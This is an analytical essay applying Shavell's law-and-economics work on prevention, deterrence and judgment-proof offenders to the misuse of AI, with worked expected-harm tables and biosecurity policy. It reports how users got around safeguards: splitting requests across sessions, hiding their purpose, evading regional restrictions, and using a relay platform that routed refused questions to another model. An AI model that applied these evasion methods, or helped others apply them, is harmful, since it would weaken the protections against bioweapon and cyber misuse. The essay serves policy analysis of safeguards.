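Prevention is more attractive when offenders will probably escape punishment, or when no feasible punishment is heavy enough to deter them. But prevention also requires someone to recognise the danger in advance. If the authorities don't know how risky it is to leave a live wire exposed, they do better to punish people whose wires hurt someone, because the injury is evidence of the risk. If they know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, they may do better to ban it.

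These considerations can conflict. An anonymous user who asks for an exploit is hard to punish, which favours blocking the request. But the company often can't tell an attacker from a professional tester, which favours waiting for more evidence. Requests about known weapons of mass destruction are easier to recognise, and the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built to block them rarely interrupt other users.

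The law can also punish a dangerous act before it hurts anyone, as it does with attempted murder. Shavell shows that this can deter people who have too little to lose to be deterred by punishment for actual harm alone. Suppose an act brings someone $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the law punishes only actual harm, it can deter this person only if they have at least $500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing $500 costs $50 on average. If it punishes the act every time, $50 is enough. When the chance of harm is 1%, punishing only actual harm requires a hundred times as much wealth as punishing the act.

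A company that monitors AI use can act on a harmful request without waiting for the harm. This matters more when the possible disaster is rarer and larger. But monitoring makes punishment effective only against people who mind being punished.

### Offenders whom punishment can't deter

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents caused by people and firms that can't pay in full for the harm. A firm with $5 million in assets has no more to lose from causing $10 billion of harm than from causing $10 million. Prison deters people with no money, but its severity is limited too. Someone who would already get a life sentence for killing ten people risks little more by killing ten thousand.

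An attacker who expects to die is harder still to deter. If the sanction s in Becker's condition is close to zero, the expected sanction is too, even when the attacker is certain to be identified. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may have been in this position. An attacker who wants to be known for the attack may even see being identified as part of the gain.

Some of the most dangerous attackers are easier to deter than to block, so the size of the possible harm doesn't by itself determine whether punishment afterwards is enough. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND published a report on biological attacks roughly ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, or worse. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report found that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Cutting off information and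 materials may also stop a lone attacker with little training. A chatbot's refusal won't stop state programmes, which have their own scientists and laboratories, but they are easier to deter because their leaders have a country to lose.

Deterring a state still requires proof that it attacked. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, circulates naturally, and Anthropic points out that a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. A government that expected its attack to be mistaken for a natural outbreak would have little reason to fear retaliation.

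### The harm that deterrence leaves behind

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an AI system if nothing discouraged them, and the threat of punishment deters 99% of them. If the remaining ten each commit a fraud that costs $10,000, the total harm is $100,000, down from $10 million. A company could reasonably accept that loss to avoid blocking a popular feature.

Now suppose that each of the ten instead has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is

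10 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $10 billion.

The threat of punishment deters as many people as before, but the remaining harm is 100,000 times as large. To bring that harm back down to $100,000 by deterrence alone, the threat would have to deter all but one in ten million would-be misusers.

This policy would probably look like a success for a while. It would have deterred nearly everyone, and the chance that none of the remaining ten causes a disaster is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Those ten are unlikely to be typical of the original thousand, because people who carry on despite the threat care less about punishment and may be more determined in other ways.

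The 1% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that each of the ten causes a $100 billion disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |

In the last row, the possible disaster is no worse on average than the ten frauds. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios dominate policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If they are right that many of these scenarios are possible but not plausible, the lower rows apply.

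CNAS, an American security think tank, noted in August 2024 that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly attempted biological attacks but had little success, because the weapons are so hard to make and use. That record is less reassuring now. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

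*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Steph Guerra, the lead author of the RAND report, thinks most of the dangerous thresholds in biology still lie ahead. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Guerra wants defences in place before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled bioweapons work. Her argument is strong even if the true probability is in the middle of the table. A company can't learn the probability of a $100 billion disaster by letting some happen and counting them, as it can with fraud.

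### Damage in three hours

The speed of an attack matters separately from its severity. Detection can prevent harm only if someone stops the misuse before the damage becomes irreversible, and AI has made some attacks very fast.

Anthropic gives several examples of how quickly suspected ShinyHunters affiliates carried out attacks. In one intrusion, they went from one developer's stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they got from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. In a third, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

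Suppose a company is equally likely to notice and stop an ongoing attack at any moment, and takes m hours on average to do so. If the damage becomes irreversible after h hours, the chance that the company stops the attack in time is 1 − e^(−h/m).

| Average time to notice and respond | Chance of stopping a 3-hour attack | Chance of stopping a 34-hour attack | Chance of stopping a six-month project |
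|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 day | 12% | 76% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 week | 2% | 18% | Nearly 100% |

A company that reviews flags the next day would discover most three-hour attacks only after they had ended. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic reported the man who threatened its chief executive four days after his messages. Software can suspend an account faster than people can prepare a police report. But an automatic suspension within minutes relies on much the same evidence as a real-time block and makes similar mistakes.

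A fast attack doesn't always need to be prevented. If a three-hour theft costs the victim $10,000 and the thief is easy to identify and punish, deterrence may be enough. A bioweapon, by contrast, takes months to make, and judging by the last column of the table, even slow reviewers would probably have plenty of time to stop one.

A weapon may take months to build, but the user may get a useful answer from the AI within an hour, and the company can no longer withhold that help. After that, only someone who can reach the user, the laboratory or the supplies can use the remaining months to stop the work.

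Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the purpose of the work and split it across many sessions. Safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, so its bans may have come in time to prevent some harm. But by then the group had built simulation tools that ran offline, without Claude.

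### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that might help someone develop a biological weapon. They got around the company's regional restrictions or otherwise hid what they were doing. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
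|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research papers and similar material |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest class of models | Weeks of data analysis and study planning |
| How smallpox's relatives evade the immune system | Let it through | A complete grant application |
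| Venom molecules that could become painkillers or cause paralysis | Mostly let it through | A catalogue of molecules and software to optimise them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through | Design work and progress reports |

The classifiers protected the content they were built to protect, and in the bird flu case they kept the researcher off the stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

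The results in the chikungunya case were more mixed. The classifiers blocked every exchange about the original application, which proposed work at a military research institute. The research went ahead anyway, and Claude later helped edit material that described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains.

In the two toxin cases, the classifiers let most of the work through by design. They are meant to keep novices from learning to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were designing new molecules that might become medicines. Botulinum toxin, which several countries once pursued as a weapon, now treats migraine. The smallpox-family application was just as ambiguous, because knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful for strengthening or weakening it.

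This fits Shavell's point about who can recognise danger. The classifiers could recognise a plan to make a virus more transmissible, but they couldn't tell from a request for a new toxin whether the user wanted a painkiller or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical areas like these, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to limit access to vetted users and retain data to help reveal misuse.

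The cases are selected examples, and outsiders can't check them without the names. They are good evidence that the content of a request is sometimes not enough to judge it, but they don't show how often scientists misuse Claude. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases because the users were in countries it doesn't serve, so it didn't have to decide whether their research was dangerous. It would have had to make that decision about a researcher doing the same work in a country where Claude is available.

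### Vetting biologists

Vetted access gives the company some information that a classifier lacks, such as where a scientist works and what the work is for, but it can't reveal a purpose that the scientist doesn't know. The Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Those researchers could have answered every question about their intentions honestly without revealing the programme's purpose. Vetting for biology therefore has to examine the institution at least as closely as the person.

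OpenAI has also adopted vetted access for biology. In July 2025 it classified its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and released it with added safeguards, according to R&D World. It now offers several kinds of access.

| Programme | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's main models for legitimate biological work |
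| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations | A model built for life science research |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Trusted developers of defensive tools | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind |

Applicants for trusted access to OpenAI's biology models must give extra information about their organisation and what they plan to do (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). For its special access programme, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls (OpenAI, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*). In June 2026, it opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide as a research preview (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). It also supports people who build tools against future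 outbreaks (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

Two companies' rules can't cover the whole market. The chikungunya application led Anthropic to the hidden-access platform, which sent another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse. The platform's developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

### Prevention fails too

That platform is also evidence for the objection that prevention may be no more reliable than punishment. The operator returned soon after the ban. Anthropic had also helped take down the relay networks, but the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner services that don't retain data.

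Other preventive controls have similar gaps. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. ScholarPeer reports that researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants that these checks did not reliably catch, although they then patched the gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms.

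But an imperfect barrier can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose the ten undeterred misusers in the earlier example face three independent barriers that each stop 80% of attempts. Only 0.2^3, or 0.8%, of attempts get through, which cuts the expected harm from $10 billion to $80 million. In practice the barriers won't be fully independent, because someone skilled enough to get past a classifier is probably better than average at getting past a DNA supplier. The expected harm would then be higher than $80 million, though still far below $10 billion.

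If a block fails, the company is no worse off than if it had never tried to block, provided it keeps its logs. A successful block can also lead to an investigation. Anthropic began its chikungunya investigation because of an application that its classifier had already blocked, and it found a platform serving dozens of researchers.

The two approaches also have different weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that regulators know too little about particular risks and that some people who cause harm escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under those assumptions, using safety rules and liability together is generally better than using either alone. His model concerns accidents, but the reasoning also applies to misuse, because monitoring can catch some misuse that a classifier misses, and a classifier can stop some people whom no penalty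 would deter.

### Research that never happens

Blocking can also prevent good research, and the benefits of research in biology are unusually large. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. According to Owens, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic doesn't make this ability generally available in its most capable model. A small laboratory that can't pass the vetting may have to do without it.

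Whether that is worth it depends on the probabilities in the earlier table. A safeguard that stops 90% of the harm from the ten misusers saves an expected $9 billion if each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but only $900,000 if the chance is one in a million. If the safeguard cost researchers $500 million in delays, it would be worth using only in the first case.

Vetted access reduces that burden, so it is easier to justify when the probability is uncertain. Owens quotes Guerra's proposal to build large new biological datasets while limiting the most easily misused ones to legitimate scientists. This would work better for new data than for old, because biologists have traditionally published their data openly and nobody can withdraw a dataset that others have already copied.

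### Catching an attack in preparation

Detecting an earlier step can sometimes prevent the final harm. Shavell gives the example of a person who brandishes a gun before firing it. A police officer who sees the gun can take it away, which punishes the brandishing and prevents the shooting. This works whether or not the person fears punishment, so it can stop even an attacker who expects to die.

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, which leaves more room to detect misuse before the harm than a three-hour intrusion does. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) organises possible safeguards by the steps in using AI to create a biological threat. An AI company might see the planning, a DNA supplier an order, and a government agency some other sign. ScholarPeer reports that RAND wants these organisations to pool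 their warning signs, since each may dismiss its own as noise.

Pooling flags from different organisations makes it easier to identify an attacker. Suppose one researcher in a million is preparing an attack, and an AI company is 100 times as likely to flag an attacker as an innocent researcher. A flagged researcher then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker, which is too low to justify a search. If a DNA supplier independently raises an equally strong flag, the chance rises to about 1%, and a third such flag raises it to about 50%.

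The signs are not really independent, though. A virologist working on a vaccine might ask the same questions, place the same orders and buy the same equipment as an attacker, so three flags might be little better evidence than one. Pooled warnings would then mostly flag the scientists best able to protect people from an outbreak. Investigators could reduce the damage by starting with a phone call to the laboratory instead of a search warrant.

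Early warning also requires someone who can act on it. Anthropic says its findings can inform policy and, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement. After the chikungunya investigation, it told other AI companies and government authorities, and the research continued. Police can't enter a military laboratory in another country, so a warning about a state programme mainly gives other governments time to protest or prepare. A warning about an individual in the police's own country is much more useful, because officers can visit that person within the day.

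They will do so only if the company passes the warning on, which OpenAI did not do before Tumbler Ridge. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for governments and companies to set clear triggers for action before a crisis. A trigger might require a company to call the authorities within an hour if a user asks for help with a listed pathogen and has also tried to hide their identity. Other parts of the system would take much longer. RAND expects its hardest defences to take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.
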